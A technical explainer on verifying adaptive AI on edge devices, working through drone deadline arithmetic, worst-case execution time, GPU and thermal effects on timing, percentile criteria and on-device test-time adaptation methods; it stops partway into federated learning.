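# Verifying AI systems on edge devices that adapt in open environments

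## What are adaptive edge AI systems, and what does verifying them mean?

Edge AI means running machine-learning models on computers at or near the sensors that gather the data, rather than in a distant data centre. These computers, called edge devices, have tight limits on power, memory and heat. Drones, factory robots, cars and medical monitors all carry them. Engineers run models on edge devices because sending data over the network takes too long or because the connection may drop. An adaptive edge AI system changes its own configuration after release, in some cases by retraining the model on the device. Verifying a system means producing evidence, by proof, testing or monitoring, that it meets a stated requirement. This is difficult for adaptive systems mostly because the evidence must still hold after the surroundings, the model and the other machines nearby have changed.

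Most edge devices in service adapt very little. *Toward Edge General Intelligence with Agentic AI and Agentification* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes traditional edge AI as static models built for one job, such as detecting objects, and drone swarms as often following trajectories fixed in advance.

### A drone at 10 m/s

A small camera-guided drone is an agent, meaning a device that senses, decides and acts, possibly alongside others. If the drone flies at 10 m/s and its camera and model can pick out an obstacle 8 m ahead, it has 0.8 s to detect the obstacle, decide what to do and swerve before reaching it.

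Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, built a drone that dodges thrown balls. They use radar, but the speed limit they take over from earlier work applies to a camera just as well:

$$v_{max} = \frac{R}{t_{lat} + 2\sqrt{R_{sum}/a}}$$

Here $R$ is the detection range, $t_{lat}$ the delay from first detection to the command to swerve, $R_{sum}$ the clearance the drone must keep, and $a$ its sideways acceleration. With a clearance of 0.8 m and an acceleration of 10 m/s², moving aside and braking takes 0.57 s. That leaves about 0.23 s for everything the computer does. This is the deadline, the latest time at which an output is still useful or safe, so even a correct answer after 0.3 s is too late.

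The true margin is slightly smaller, because a quadrotor has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways and the formula treats it as a point. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) corrects for the rotation in its tests of a drone evading a pole. Still, 0.23 s is a long time for a small computer. On a Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap hobby board, Mandaokar and Rinner's system took about 14 ms to process each radar frame and 75 ms from first detection to the avoidance command. They conclude that detection range and agility limit the safe speed more than sensing delay does. A few milliseconds of extra delay would hardly matter to this drone, but a few tenths of a second would, as would anything that shortens the detection range. If fog cuts the range from 8 m to 5 m, the drone has 0.5 s to avoid the obstacle but needs 0.57 s for the swerve alone, so it could not avoid it even if the computer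 responded instantly.

An open environment is one whose conditions and other actors nobody can list in full before release. Zhou (2022), in *Open-environment Machine Learning*, names four things that may change: new classes of object appear, input features come and go, the data distribution shifts, and the objective varies. For a drone, these might be a kite string, a dead second camera, low winter sun, and an operator who now wants battery life more than speed. Environment drift is change of this kind over time in the data or conditions a system meets.

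Zhou argues that simulating the changes beforehand and training on them works only when designers know, or can at least estimate, what will change and how. In most practical tasks, he says, they don't. He also concedes that learning is hopeless if the data can change arbitrarily at every moment, and the methods he reviews assume that the present resembles the recent past. Any guarantee for an open environment depends on a similar assumption, which is usually the first thing to look for.

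Learning drift is change in a model's behaviour caused by its own updates after release, and it can happen even when the world around the model stays the same. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) points out that safe deployment requires regular updates, but that even benign ones can badly disturb a model, most notably through catastrophic forgetting, where training on new data wipes out older skills. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives forgetting as the reason current large language models are mostly static, and warns that a continually learning model could lose its safety training by accident or through data planted by a malicious user. Running today's model on images recorded last month separates the two drifts, because the images are the same and any change in the answers since then is learning drift.

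### The loop

Pittorino and Roveri (2026), in *Position Paper*, offer a compact description of such systems, which they call the agent-system-environment loop. At each moment observations and budgets come in, the system produces an output, and a rule decides whether to change the system before the next moment:

$$\hat y_t = f_{s_t}(o_t)$$

gives the output,

$$a_t = \rho(o_t, s_t, c_t)$$

selects the change, if there is to be one, and

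$$s_{t+1} = g(s_t, a_t)$$

puts that change into force.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the drone |
|---|---|---|
| $o_t$ | observations at time $t$ | the current camera image |
| $c_t$ | operating conditions and budgets | 0.23 s to answer, 40% battery, a hot chip |
| $s_t$ | the state of the deployed system | model weights, numerical precision, memory, calibration |
| $f_{s_t}$ | the computation that this state carries out | the obstacle detector as now configured |
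| $\hat y_t$ | the output | "obstacle, 7 m, slightly left" |
| $\rho$ | the adaptation rule | "if the chip is hot, use the smaller model" |
| $a_t$ | the change the rule selects, if any | switch to the smaller model |
| $g$ | the step that applies the change | the new configuration, in force from the next image |

In the loop's name, "agent" means only the adaptation rule, though the word would usually mean the whole drone.

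The loop's $a_t$ covers very different kinds of change, which matters for verification. Lowering precision or stopping the computation early selects from a set of options that engineers can list and check individually before release, whereas updating the weights produces a model that nobody has examined. Some systems adapt without retraining and fall in between. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained one controller of only 2,084 parameters to imitate 1,000 specialised ones, then flew it on ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 g to 2.4 kg. The controller adjusts to an unfamiliar aircraft within milliseconds through its internal memory, while its weights stay fixed. A verifier therefore has a fixed program to study, but the program's response depends on what has happened earlier in the flight.

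The other feature is the accounting. Pittorino and Roveri split the total cost into $C_{run}$, the cost of running the current configuration, and $C_{chg}$, the cost of changing it, and both draw on the same battery and processor. The adaptation rule should then solve

$$\max_{\rho}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(\hat y_t, y_t) - \lambda\,(C_{run}+C_{chg})\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{viol}(c_t)\Big] \le \epsilon_t$$

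The goal is to maximise the expected usefulness $u$ of the outputs over $T$ steps, minus cost weighted by $\lambda$, while keeping the expected number of budget violations under an allowance $\epsilon_t$. Usefulness is judged against the correct answers $y_t$, which may arrive late or never. The illustrative version of $\mathrm{viol}$ adds one for each breach of the latency, energy, bandwidth or privacy budget, so a deadline missed by a millisecond counts the same as one missed by a second. The limit also applies only to an average. This constraint is suitable for a smart speaker but too weak for the drone.

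### Must edge AI adapt?

The loop comes with the thesis that edge AI and adaptive edge AI are in practice the same thing, because a fixed configuration must eventually fail in one of two ways. It may exceed its budgets, for example when an overheating chip slows itself down and the same model takes longer to process the same image. Or it may become unreliable because the inputs have moved away from the training data and the model makes wrong predictions with high confidence. These errors tend to occur in short periods of low light or motion blur, so average accuracy hides them.

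Part of this is true by definition. Pittorino and Roveri define edge AI as systems that deliver utility over time under changing budgets, so a system that can't cope with changing budgets doesn't count as edge AI. They also concede that a fixed configuration may remain adequate over short periods or in tightly controlled settings, such as industrial inspection under stable light and constant temperature. The rest is an empirical claim about how often real deployments leave the range of conditions their designers planned for. That claim is plausible for a drone outdoors, but it doesn't establish that the drone should retrain itself, since switching among prepared configurations already counts as adaptation in Pittorino and Roveri's sense.

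Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, make the bolder claim that a deployed agent should never stop learning if it still receives a trustworthy reward signal and the world is too complex to master in training. In their simulated pendulum with a rusting joint, a frozen controller fails as friction builds up, while one that continues to learn keeps working. Their commercial example is the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose matching algorithm learns from live results and brings in more than $30 million of extra revenue a year. But a poor match delays a passenger by some minutes, and Lyft still ran extensive experiments before the global rollout. A drone in flight gets no such stream of feedback, because nobody labels its images and a collision is a reward signal that arrives too late. Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to cases where feedback exists, and contrast a robot vacuum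 cleaner in an instrumented factory with the same machine in a home.

The main argument for frozen models is that engineers can gather evidence about a model that doesn't change while they test it, catalogue its failures and measure its limits. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, builds on this argument in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which is static in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. With learned AI, a manufacturer may collect flight data, retrain offline and release a new version, provided that each version goes through safety assurance. With learning AI, nobody can qualify each version, so the assurance would have to cover the learning process itself, and the FAA treats that as a research topic. Freezing slows updates because the need to assure each release limits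 how often releases can come, and aircraft keep using the old model in the meantime.

Behdin and colleagues reply that fixed policies are no safer, because they either degrade or need human intervention. This shows that frozen models carry risk, but not that self-updating models carry less, which is the comparison that matters for a machine that can hurt people. For the drone, a frozen model with periodic releases and a set of settings checked in advance looks like the better default, at least until someone can check an update about as fast as the device can make one.

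### Proof, testing and monitoring

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that most verification methods need a specification. A requirement such as "Stay 0.8 m from every obstacle" is easy to write down, but it is hard to specify what a branch looks like in a photograph. In conventional engineering, designers trace each low-level requirement back to a higher-level one. The FAA observes that they can't do this for a neural network, because its thousands of weights don't correspond to particular requirements.

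*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) defines formal verification as using mathematics to prove or disprove that a system is correct with respect to a formal specification. The swerve formula is a very small proof that the drone clears any stationary post, tested or not, if it detects the post at 8 m, responds within 0.23 s and can accelerate at 10 m/s². The proof does not cover whether the camera detects a glass door at 8 m. More generally, *IDDMBSE* (2026), which presents an engineering method for autonomous systems, states that model checking needs abstractions that quickly lose fidelity, because it exhaustively searches a simplified model for violations.

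Testing runs the real system or a detailed simulation of it. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes between looking for any failure, looking for the most likely one, and estimating the probability of failure. Mandaokar and Rinner's drone avoided the ball in all 20 tethered indoor flights and all 39 outdoor manoeuvres. These results are good evidence that real motors and radar behave roughly as the formula assumes. But no number of successes proves that a failure doesn't exist, and these tests covered only speeds up to 5 m/s and balls of three sizes.

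A runtime monitor checks the running system and raises an alarm when a condition fails. It checks the actual flight, and it can work where engineers had no adequate model at design time. However, it checks only what it measures, and it raises the alarm only after the condition has failed. An alarm at 0.23 s, just after the deadline, is too late for the swerve. The monitor therefore needs an earlier threshold and usually a fallback controller, which is a simple, verified controller that takes over when the learned one may be unsafe.

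These kinds of evidence depend on one another. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes how proofs supply conditions for the monitor to check, tests near known failures show where to set the monitor's threshold, and failed tests expose false assumptions in the proofs. Tests are needed to set the threshold because a specification doesn't establish how low the model's confidence can fall before problems start.

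An update calls the proof, the tests and the monitor's calibration into question at once, because all three were based on the old weights. *Neural Barriers* (2026) addresses one part of the problem, the error interval around a learned model's predictions, by discarding the calibration data at each update and collecting new data for the new model. The interval therefore has little data behind it just after the switch, when a bad update would first do harm.

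### Always, or almost always

A hard requirement allows no exceptions, so every answer must arrive within 0.23 s. Verifying it requires an upper bound on the worst-case execution time, the longest the task can take on the given hardware. A statistical requirement allows a stated share of failures, and engineers often express it as a limit on tail latency, the response time exceeded in, say, 1 run in 100. If the camera delivers 30 images a second, 1 late answer in 100 means about one every three seconds. Isolated late answers may be harmless, because the next image arrives 33 ms later. But an overheated chip produces late answers in a row, and the 1-in-100 figure can be the same in both cases.

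Statistical guarantees also hold only relative to a distribution. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), written for industrial process control, takes a trained controller and returns one of three verdicts: deploy it, abstain and use a conventional controller, or reject it. The rule is deliberately cautious, since a wrong "deploy" can cause a safety violation while an abstention only reduces performance somewhat. But the verdict applies under a distribution of operating stresses that somebody has to specify beforehand, and in an open environment that distribution is the part most likely to be wrong. A hard guarantee has the same problem, because its assumptions about range and acceleration can also fail without anyone noticing.

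### How the difficulties feed each other

Timing, learning and the presence of other agents are each hard to verify alone, and harder to verify together. For example, adaptation uses time that the system needs to meet its deadlines. *Tempora* (2026) criticises the usual evaluations of on-device adaptation for assuming unlimited processing time, and cites one method that runs 810 times slower than plain inference. If the plain model needed 10 ms per image, that method would need 8.1 s, during which the drone, at 10 m/s, would fly 81 m. Other methods need less computation. *Neural Barriers* keeps learning off the control path, so the controller uses the previous model while a new one trains. On a small board, training would still draw on the same limited power and cooling as the controller.

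Delay also affects how agents interact. If a second drone approaches head-on, also at 10 m/s, the closing speed is 20 m/s. For moving obstacles, Mandaokar and Rinner set a stricter condition, requiring the swerve to be complete before the gap closes to 0.8 m. With a range of 8 m, one drone swerving alone can meet this condition only up to a closing speed of 18 m/s, even with no computing delay. Both drones therefore have to swerve, in opposite directions, and by the same arithmetic each has 77 ms to react. Two drones with the radar system's 75 ms response would just manage it. If a background update delays one of them by 50 ms, they end up about 12 cm short of the separation they need, although either drone, tested alone against a post, would pass with 100 ms to spare.

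Other agents also change the data. Behdin and colleagues describe how each match Lyft makes moves a driver, which changes the supply of drivers that the algorithm learns from next. Drones that share airspace also change the data their models learn from. If neighbouring drones learn to give one drone more room, its camera will record fewer close passes. A model that keeps training on recent data will then have fewer and fewer examples to stop its close-range behaviour from drifting. Near misses in the fleet's logs would fall during those weeks, just as they would if the model were improving.

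## Can an edge device guarantee that a fixed model meets its deadline?

A fixed model is the easiest case for timing, but whether a device can guarantee that it meets its deadline still depends mostly on the chip. Engineers can prove that every output arrives on time if the processor is simple and its maker has documented its timing. Nobody can prove this yet for boards such as Nvidia's Jetson series, which put a few processor cores and a graphics processing unit (GPU) on one chip. Engineers measure the timing of these boards instead, but experiments from 2026 show that a change in load or temperature can easily invalidate the measurements.

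### The longest run of a single task

No method can bound the running time of every program, because it would also have to solve the halting problem by determining whether any given program ever stops, which is impossible. *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, the standard survey of the subject by Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, explains that real-time programmers avoid this difficulty by giving every loop and recursion a known limit. A fixed neural network suits this rule well because it performs the same multiplications for every image, so the number of steps hardly depends on the input. Exceptions tend to come in the final steps, such as merging overlapping detections, which takes longer in a crowded scene.

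Static analysis derives an upper bound on a program's running time without running it. The tool reconstructs a graph of every possible path through the machine code, limits how many times each loop can repeat, and discards paths whose conditions contradict each other. It then uses a model of the processor to find the longest time each block of instructions could take, and adds up these times along the slowest path. The bound is safe if no run can exceed it, and tight if it is only slightly above the true worst case.

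Caches make it hard to get tight bounds on execution time. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data and instructions, and a single instruction can take orders of magnitude longer when the processor has to fetch from main memory. The analysis can assume fast access only for items that are certain to be in the cache. It must allow for slow access to everything else, which raises the bound.

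On many processors, the tool can't safely assume the slower outcome at each step either. Wilhelm and colleagues give the example of the Motorola ColdFire 5307, where finding an instruction in the cache can make the whole program slower. The processor uses the time saved to fetch instructions along a guessed branch, and a wrong guess overwrites useful cache contents. Recovering from that takes longer than a cache miss would have. The tool therefore has to follow both outcomes, and the number of cases multiplies.

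Measurement requires no processor model. Engineers run the task many times on the real board and record the longest time, which generally underestimates the worst case because the tests cover only some of the possible runs. To compensate, they often add a margin, such as 20%. *Overview on Static Timing Analysis*, a page from Hamburg's technical university (TUHH), calls this "highly unsafe" because nothing guarantees that the test inputs triggered the worst behaviour. For a neural network, the inputs probably matter less than the state of the machine, especially what else is running and how hot the chip is.

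Hardware designers can remove some of the uncertainty about timing. *MultiVic* (2025) describes a processor for neural networks in which each core works from its own small memory, while a management core delivers the data on a schedule fixed when the program is compiled. Designers can then calculate in advance when each computation starts. They still have to assume a worst-case model for the main memory.

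GPUs are much further from a usable bound. A GPU runs its threads in groups called warps, usually of 32, and many warps share one streaming multiprocessor, the GPU's basic compute unit. In *Bounding the WCET of a GPU Thread Block with a Multi-Phase Representation*, Jeanmougin, Carle and Rochange (2025) bound the time for one block of warps by adding to each warp's running time the delay that higher-priority warps can cause. They assume that memory accesses never delay one another, which they admit is unlikely in practice, and that the chip has no data cache. They also take the execution path from a simulation, and they use a simulator instead of a real chip because manufacturers do not publish the internals. They call static timing guarantees for GPU software an open problem, so for now a "worst-case" time quoted for a Jetson's GPU is the longest time observed.

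### Several tasks on one processor

A worst-case execution time describes a task that runs without interruption, but the processor in a drone also has to read sensors and drive motors. What has to meet the deadline is the response time, measured from the moment a task becomes ready until it finishes, including any interruptions. Engineers call the check that every task's response time fits its deadline schedulability analysis. For tasks with fixed priorities on one processor, they solve

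$$R_i = C_i + \sum_{j \in hp(i)} \left\lceil \frac{R_i}{T_j} \right\rceil C_j$$

Here $R_i$ is the worst-case response time of task $i$ and $C_i$ is its worst-case execution time. The sum runs over all tasks with higher priority, each of which needs up to $C_j$ of processor time every $T_j$. The brackets round up because an interruption that has started must finish. $R_i$ appears on both sides because a longer response time allows more interruptions. *k2Q* (2015) presents this equation as exact when the response time is no longer than the task's own period.

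Suppose an obstacle detector takes 60 ms and has to run every 100 ms, while a control task with higher priority takes 5 ms every 20 ms. The calculation starts with $R = 60$. The control task runs three times in 60 ms, which brings the total to 75 ms. It can start a fourth time within those 75 ms, which brings the total to 80 ms. It doesn't start again before 80 ms, so the detector's response time is 80 ms and it meets its deadline with 20 ms to spare.

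If heat slows inference to 80 ms, the same procedure gives 100, then 105, then 110 ms, and the detector misses its deadline. The processor has 105 ms of work in every 100 ms, so if the software queues images instead of dropping them, each is delayed more than the one before.

| Inference time, uninterrupted | Response time | Deadline of 100 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 60 ms | 80 ms | met |
| 72 ms (60 ms plus a 20% margin) | 97 ms | met |
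| 75 ms | 100 ms | just met |
| 80 ms | 110 ms | missed |

The true limit is 75 ms, which is 25% above the measured 60 ms. An engineer who added only the usual 20% to the measurement would approve this system. Any further task, such as training on the device, adds its own term to the sum if it has higher priority.

The equation also assumes that the operating system enforces the priorities, which ordinary Linux scheduling does not do. Chen, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?*, tested this on a computer that serves the control system of DIII-D, a US fusion facility. The computer is a server with an AMD processor and an Nvidia A100 GPU, so a drone's computer would run at different speeds but have the same scheduling problem. One of their models estimates the state of the plasma 1,000 times a second and needs about 0.33 ms each time on one processor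 core. It missed no deadlines when it shared that core with one other busy process, but with four it missed 19,935 of 20,000, and the median response took 5.3 seconds.

The likely cause is overload, as in the detector example. Linux divides a core roughly evenly among busy processes. With five of them, the model gets about 0.2 ms of every millisecond, which is less than it needs, so a queue builds up. Moving the model to the A100 barely helped. It still missed 18,937 deadlines because a thread on the crowded core had to start each GPU computation.

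Chen and colleagues then switched on real-time priority, a Linux setting called SCHED_FIFO that lets a task run ahead of all ordinary processes. The misses fell to zero, and the slowest response under the same load took 0.343 ms. The fix is simple, but a test with one background process would not have shown that it was needed. The setting is also not always available. On the facility's other GPU computer, ordinary user accounts cannot use real-time priority.

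With priorities in place, simple addition predicts response times quite well on a processor core. When Chen and colleagues ran nine small networks on one core, they could predict each network's 99th-percentile response time by summing the times of the networks ahead of it. The typical error was within 5%, and the largest was 20%.

### Sharing the memory and the GPU

Priorities determine which task gets a core, but they don't control access to the GPU's compute units or to the memory, which all the cores and the GPU of a Jetson share.

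Swami (2026), in *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, ran the same small image classifier on the CPU and on the GPU of a Jetson Orin Nano Super, for a hypothetical medical device that needs an answer every 100 ms. On the idle board, the CPU version took 14.5 ms on average. Swami then loaded the CPU to 75%, filled half the memory, opened four Bluetooth connections and wrote to the disk. The CPU version's average rose to 104 ms and its 99th percentile to 165.1 ms, while the GPU version stayed below 11 ms. The classifier's outputs did not change, so both versions would have passed an accuracy test.

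Swami concludes that the GPU path isolates timing from the load, but concedes that the two versions also differ in software and numerical precision. The conclusion is sound for the loads tested but too broad as a general rule. In the fusion experiment, the busy processes occupied the core that started the GPU's work, and the GPU version failed almost as badly as the processor version.

Reserving a core for that job does not fully solve the problem either. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) reserved one core of a workstation solely for starting inference on the GPU, while running heavy disk and memory traffic on the other cores. One image classifier had a median time of 0.832 ms, but its fastest and slowest times across 50,000 runs differed by 97.99 ms. Sinha and colleagues attribute such stalls to the operating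 system and the GPU driver, which even an isolated core has to use.

In their alternative, the processor starts a program on the GPU once, and from then on the GPU itself checks for new camera frames, processes them and sends out the results. Under the same background load, the gap between the fastest and slowest runs ranged from 9 to 86 microseconds across five models. Sinha and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, also built a 60 Hz camera-to-display system this way. The variation in delay from camera to screen fell from 4.83 ms to 0.66 ms, and the longest delay fell from 18.83 ms to 13.35 ms.

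This is the most promising of the recent results for safety work because it removes a cause of delay that nobody knows how to bound, but it does not produce a bound. The method needs a fixed memory layout and a locked GPU clock, and it does not control competition for the GPU's cache and memory bandwidth. When Sinha and colleagues ran five such loops on the same GPU instead of one, the longest delays rose.

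Where several models must share a GPU, engineers can try to partition it. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, compared three Nvidia mechanisms:

- Multi-Process Service lets several programs use the GPU at once, without separating them.
- Multi-Instance GPU divides the compute units and the memory in hardware. The A100 supports it, but the Jetson boards in the study do not.
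- Green Contexts reserve compute units for each program in software, but leave the memory shared.

In each test, one program ran at the highest rate it could sustain while a second gradually increased its rate. With hardware partitions on the A100, the programs missed almost no deadlines, although a few misses occurred with the larger models. Green Contexts on the Jetson Orin Nano failed to isolate the programs, even though each had its own compute units. With both running, the board drew close to its 20 W power limit, so the GPU clock repeatedly dropped to about half its maximum and slowed both programs.

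Martín and colleagues repeated the test on the larger Jetson AGX Orin, which can draw 50 W, with its clock fixed at the Nano's top speed. The misses almost disappeared. Even when partitioning works, it reduces throughput. With half of the Nano's compute units, the largest model processed 18 images a second instead of 33.

Sharing a GPU can also cause delays that no test of a single model would reveal. Chen and colleagues ran a set of small, fast models together on the A100 without missing a deadline. When they added two large models, 8.8% of the 1 kHz computations finished late. Giving the small models priority did not prevent this, because the GPU doesn't interrupt a computation that has already started. They then moved the small models to a processor core. This should have saved time but, as on the ColdFire, it caused delays instead. One of the large models began to miss deadlines, 112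 times in 36,000. The GPU had less work and lowered its clock speed between bursts, and 104 of the misses happened at the lower speed.

Some schedulers don't use a worst-case execution time. *DARIS* (Babaei, 2025) plans with the longest time observed in a recent window, and divides each network into stages so that urgent work can run between them. On a desktop GPU with more work than it could complete, no high-priority task missed its deadline in the main experiments. Babaei states that this is not a guarantee. The estimate is based on past runs, so when something suddenly slows the GPU, the first tasks affected are scheduled using an outdated estimate.

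### Heat

Heat is harder to test for than contention because it takes minutes to build up. In *ThermE*, Lu, Wang and Liu (2026) ran a language model continuously for 150 minutes on a Jetson AGX Orin in a chamber at 48 °C. The clocks held steady for the first 22 minutes while the chip warmed, so a ten-minute benchmark in the same chamber would have missed the slowdown that followed. At 98.6 °C the board's protection began to lower the GPU clock, and about a minute and a half later it lowered the processor clock as well. The first reductions were only 6.7% and 3.5%. But between minutes 45 and 150 the delay before the model's first word reached 2.43 times the reference average, and the clocks recovered only after a restart.

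Lu and colleagues also found that when only the GPU was working, the processor cores warmed by 0.86 °C for each degree the GPU gained. A heavy GPU load can therefore lengthen the control task on the processor, which undermines the response-time equation's assumption that execution times are independent constants.

How much heat slows a model depends on the board and its cooling. *Seeing at the Edge* (2026) reports sustained runs of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. A Jetson's temperature levelled off below 65 °C. A Raspberry Pi running the model on its own processor began to throttle (lower its clock speed to avoid overheating) after 14 to 17 minutes and lost about 24% of its speed. When the model ran on a neural accelerator attached to the same Pi, its speed held steady and the temperature stayed below 56 °C.

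A 24% loss of speed makes each computation take about 32% longer, so the 60 ms detector would need 79 ms. That exceeds both the 20% margin and the 75 ms the schedule allows. If the control task slows down by the same proportion, the schedule fails once everything takes about 18% longer.

A cautious designer could try to guarantee the deadline at the slowest clock the board may impose. According to Lu and colleagues, protection on such chips can cut frequencies by up to half. Assuming computing time doubles when the clock halves, the control task would need 10 ms every 20 ms, and inference could take at most 50 ms at the reduced speed. The detector would therefore have to finish in 25 ms on a cool chip, less than half of what it takes now. I suspect few product teams would accept a model that small just for hot weather, so most look for ways to avoid throttling.

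Roy, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat*, simulated a robot in desert heat. Their model of the chip's temperature is

$$T_{t+1} = T_t + \frac{\Delta t}{\tau}\left(T_{amb} + R_{th}P_t - T_t\right)$$

In each time step $\Delta t$, the chip's temperature moves a little towards a final value, which equals the air temperature $T_{amb}$ plus the power $P_t$ times the thermal resistance $R_{th}$. The time constant $\tau$, here 30 s, determines how quickly it approaches that value. A chip that runs the largest detector non-stop draws 25 W, so with a thermal resistance of 2 °C per watt it settles 50 °C above the air temperature. Throttling starts at 90 °C, so under this load the chip eventually throttles whenever the air is warmer than 40 °C.

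In the model, the longest time the robot goes without a timely detection depends on how long the chip stays throttled. In air at 45 °C, a throttled chip draws 15 W and cools towards 75 °C. It takes about 12 s to fall from 90 °C to 85 °C, where throttling ends, and the longest gap in the simulation was 12.5 s. In air at 55 °C, the throttled chip cools only towards 85 °C and never gets below it, so throttling lasts until the end of the two-minute mission, and the longest gap was 91 s. Roy and colleagues chose these parameters themselves, which are harsher than those of a well-ventilated Jetson. The exact gaps matter less than the increase from seconds to the whole remaining mission when the air is 10 °C warmer.

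Their remedy forecasts the chip's temperature five seconds ahead and switches to a smaller detector before throttling begins. In the simulation, it prevented throttling entirely but somewhat reduced accuracy. A simple temperature threshold did about as well when tuned for the right chip and air temperature. Lu and colleagues tested a similar forecasting system on a real Jetson. With it, 5.7% of requests missed their service targets, compared with 12.3% for the best alternative, which is a useful gain but still far from a guarantee.

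### What a percentile allows

Since a timing bound cannot be proven on these boards, Swami proposes accepting a system based on its 99th percentile, which means at least 99% of answers must arrive within 100 ms. This is much better than checking the average. With the processor only 25% loaded, Swami's classifier averaged 33.4 ms, well under the limit, but its 99th percentile was 111.4 ms.

The measurements behind the 165.1 ms figure cross the 100 ms limit at the 75th percentile, so about a quarter of the answers were late. Swami interprets the figure to mean that 1% of the answers exceeded the budget by 65%, which leaves out most of the late answers. Anyone reporting a failed percentile test should also report the share of late answers, because a percentile alone is easy to misread.

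A system that meets the 99th-percentile criterion may still be late fairly often. At 10 answers a second, the criterion allows one late answer every 10 seconds on average, or 360 an hour. It also sets no limit on how late those answers can be. The 98 ms stall that Sinha and colleagues recorded was a rare event in 50,000 runs, and a 99th percentile would not have shown it.

It also does not limit how many deadlines are missed in a row, which is the danger noted earlier for an overheated chip. If the 360 misses are scattered at random, three in a row occur about once in 28 hours of operation, but if they all come together, a drone at 10 m/s flies 360 m without a timely detection.

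Whether a late cycle is tolerable depends on how long the device can manage with old information. Suppose the software discards late results, as in Roy and colleagues' simulation. An obstacle may come into range just after the camera has taken an image, so the drone waits up to one period $T$ for the next. Each late cycle costs another period, and the first timely answer takes its response time $R$. After $m$ late cycles in a row, the total delay is at most

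$$(m+1)\,T + R$$

The detector has a period of 100 ms and a response time of 80 ms, so the delay is 180 ms if no cycle is late and 280 ms if one is. The drone from the earlier example has about 230 ms at 10 m/s, so it cannot tolerate even one late cycle at the wrong moment, and the 99th-percentile criterion is unsuitable for it. At 8 m/s it has about 430 ms and can tolerate two late cycles in a row. A bedside display that shows a slowly changing average could tolerate many more.

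A limit on consecutive misses therefore ties the timing requirement to the physical danger, unlike a percentile. It is also easier to enforce during operation, because a counter can slow the drone or switch to the fallback controller after the second late cycle in a row, whereas estimating a 99th percentile takes hundreds of cycles. The counter has to run where the overload cannot delay it, for example on a separate small processor.

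A limit of two late cycles in a row is not sufficient alone, because a detector that is late in two of every three cycles would always meet it. For the drone at 8 m/s, a sensible criterion would allow at most 1 late cycle in 100 and never more than two in a row. Engineers would have to test the detector with every other task running, at the highest air temperature the drone is rated for, and for well over the 22 minutes the Jetson took to start slowing down.

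## How do models adapt on the device, and how does adaptation go wrong?

A device can adapt its model by adjusting anything from a few stored averages to every weight. It usually has no labels, so it must rely on the model's own predictions to guide the changes. Test-time adaptation means adjusting a deployed model using the unlabelled inputs it receives. It often restores much of the accuracy lost when conditions change, but over long streams of data, most published methods leave the model less accurate than the original.

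In *EmbodiTTA* (Ma, Kwon and Ma, 2025), a recognition model's accuracy fell from 94% on objects indoors to 49% on the same objects outdoors. The model's weights had not changed, so environment drift caused the whole loss. Adaptation is meant to recover the lost accuracy, but every update adds some learning drift.

### From new averages to fleet-wide training

The lightest form of adaptation recomputes normalization statistics. Many image networks contain layers that rescale the signals passing through them, one channel at a time:

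$$x' = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the signal's mean and standard deviation, which the network stores during training, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and shift. Fog lowers image contrast, so the stored $\mu$ and $\sigma$ no longer fit, and the device replaces them with values from recent images. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) tested this on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs in ten classes with artificial noise, blur and bad weather. The error rate fell from 40.8% to 17.3% without further training.

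*NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) is a related method that works on networks that store no such statistics. It keeps a running average of the features that enter the final classification layer and subtracts that average from each new image's features. On ImageNet-C, which applies similar corruptions to photographs in 1,000 classes, 64 images were enough to raise accuracy from 55.6% to 59.2%.

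Entropy minimization goes further and trains $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which make up less than 1% of the parameters, to make the predictions more confident. Wang and colleagues introduced Tent, which works this way and cut the CIFAR-10-C error to 14.3%. Tent does not always help, even at first. When they moved a model from plain handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, it raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

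With pseudo-labels, the device trains the model on its own confident answers as if they were correct labels. Many recent methods take these labels from a "teacher", a second copy of the model. The teacher's weights are a slow running average of the weights of the "student", the copy being trained.

Adapters confine changes to a small part added to the model. *Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) trains an extra layer and leaves the core network unchanged, so an engineer can restore the original model by removing the layer.

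On-device training can change any weight, and it makes the most sense when the device gets real feedback, such as a user's correction or a robot's fall. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026) updates a robot's controller using a critic, a learned estimate of how well an action will turn out.

The heaviest form pools updates across a fleet, usually by federated learning. Each device trains on its own data and sends only its weight changes to a server, which averages them and sends the new model to everyone:

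$$w_{new} = w + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

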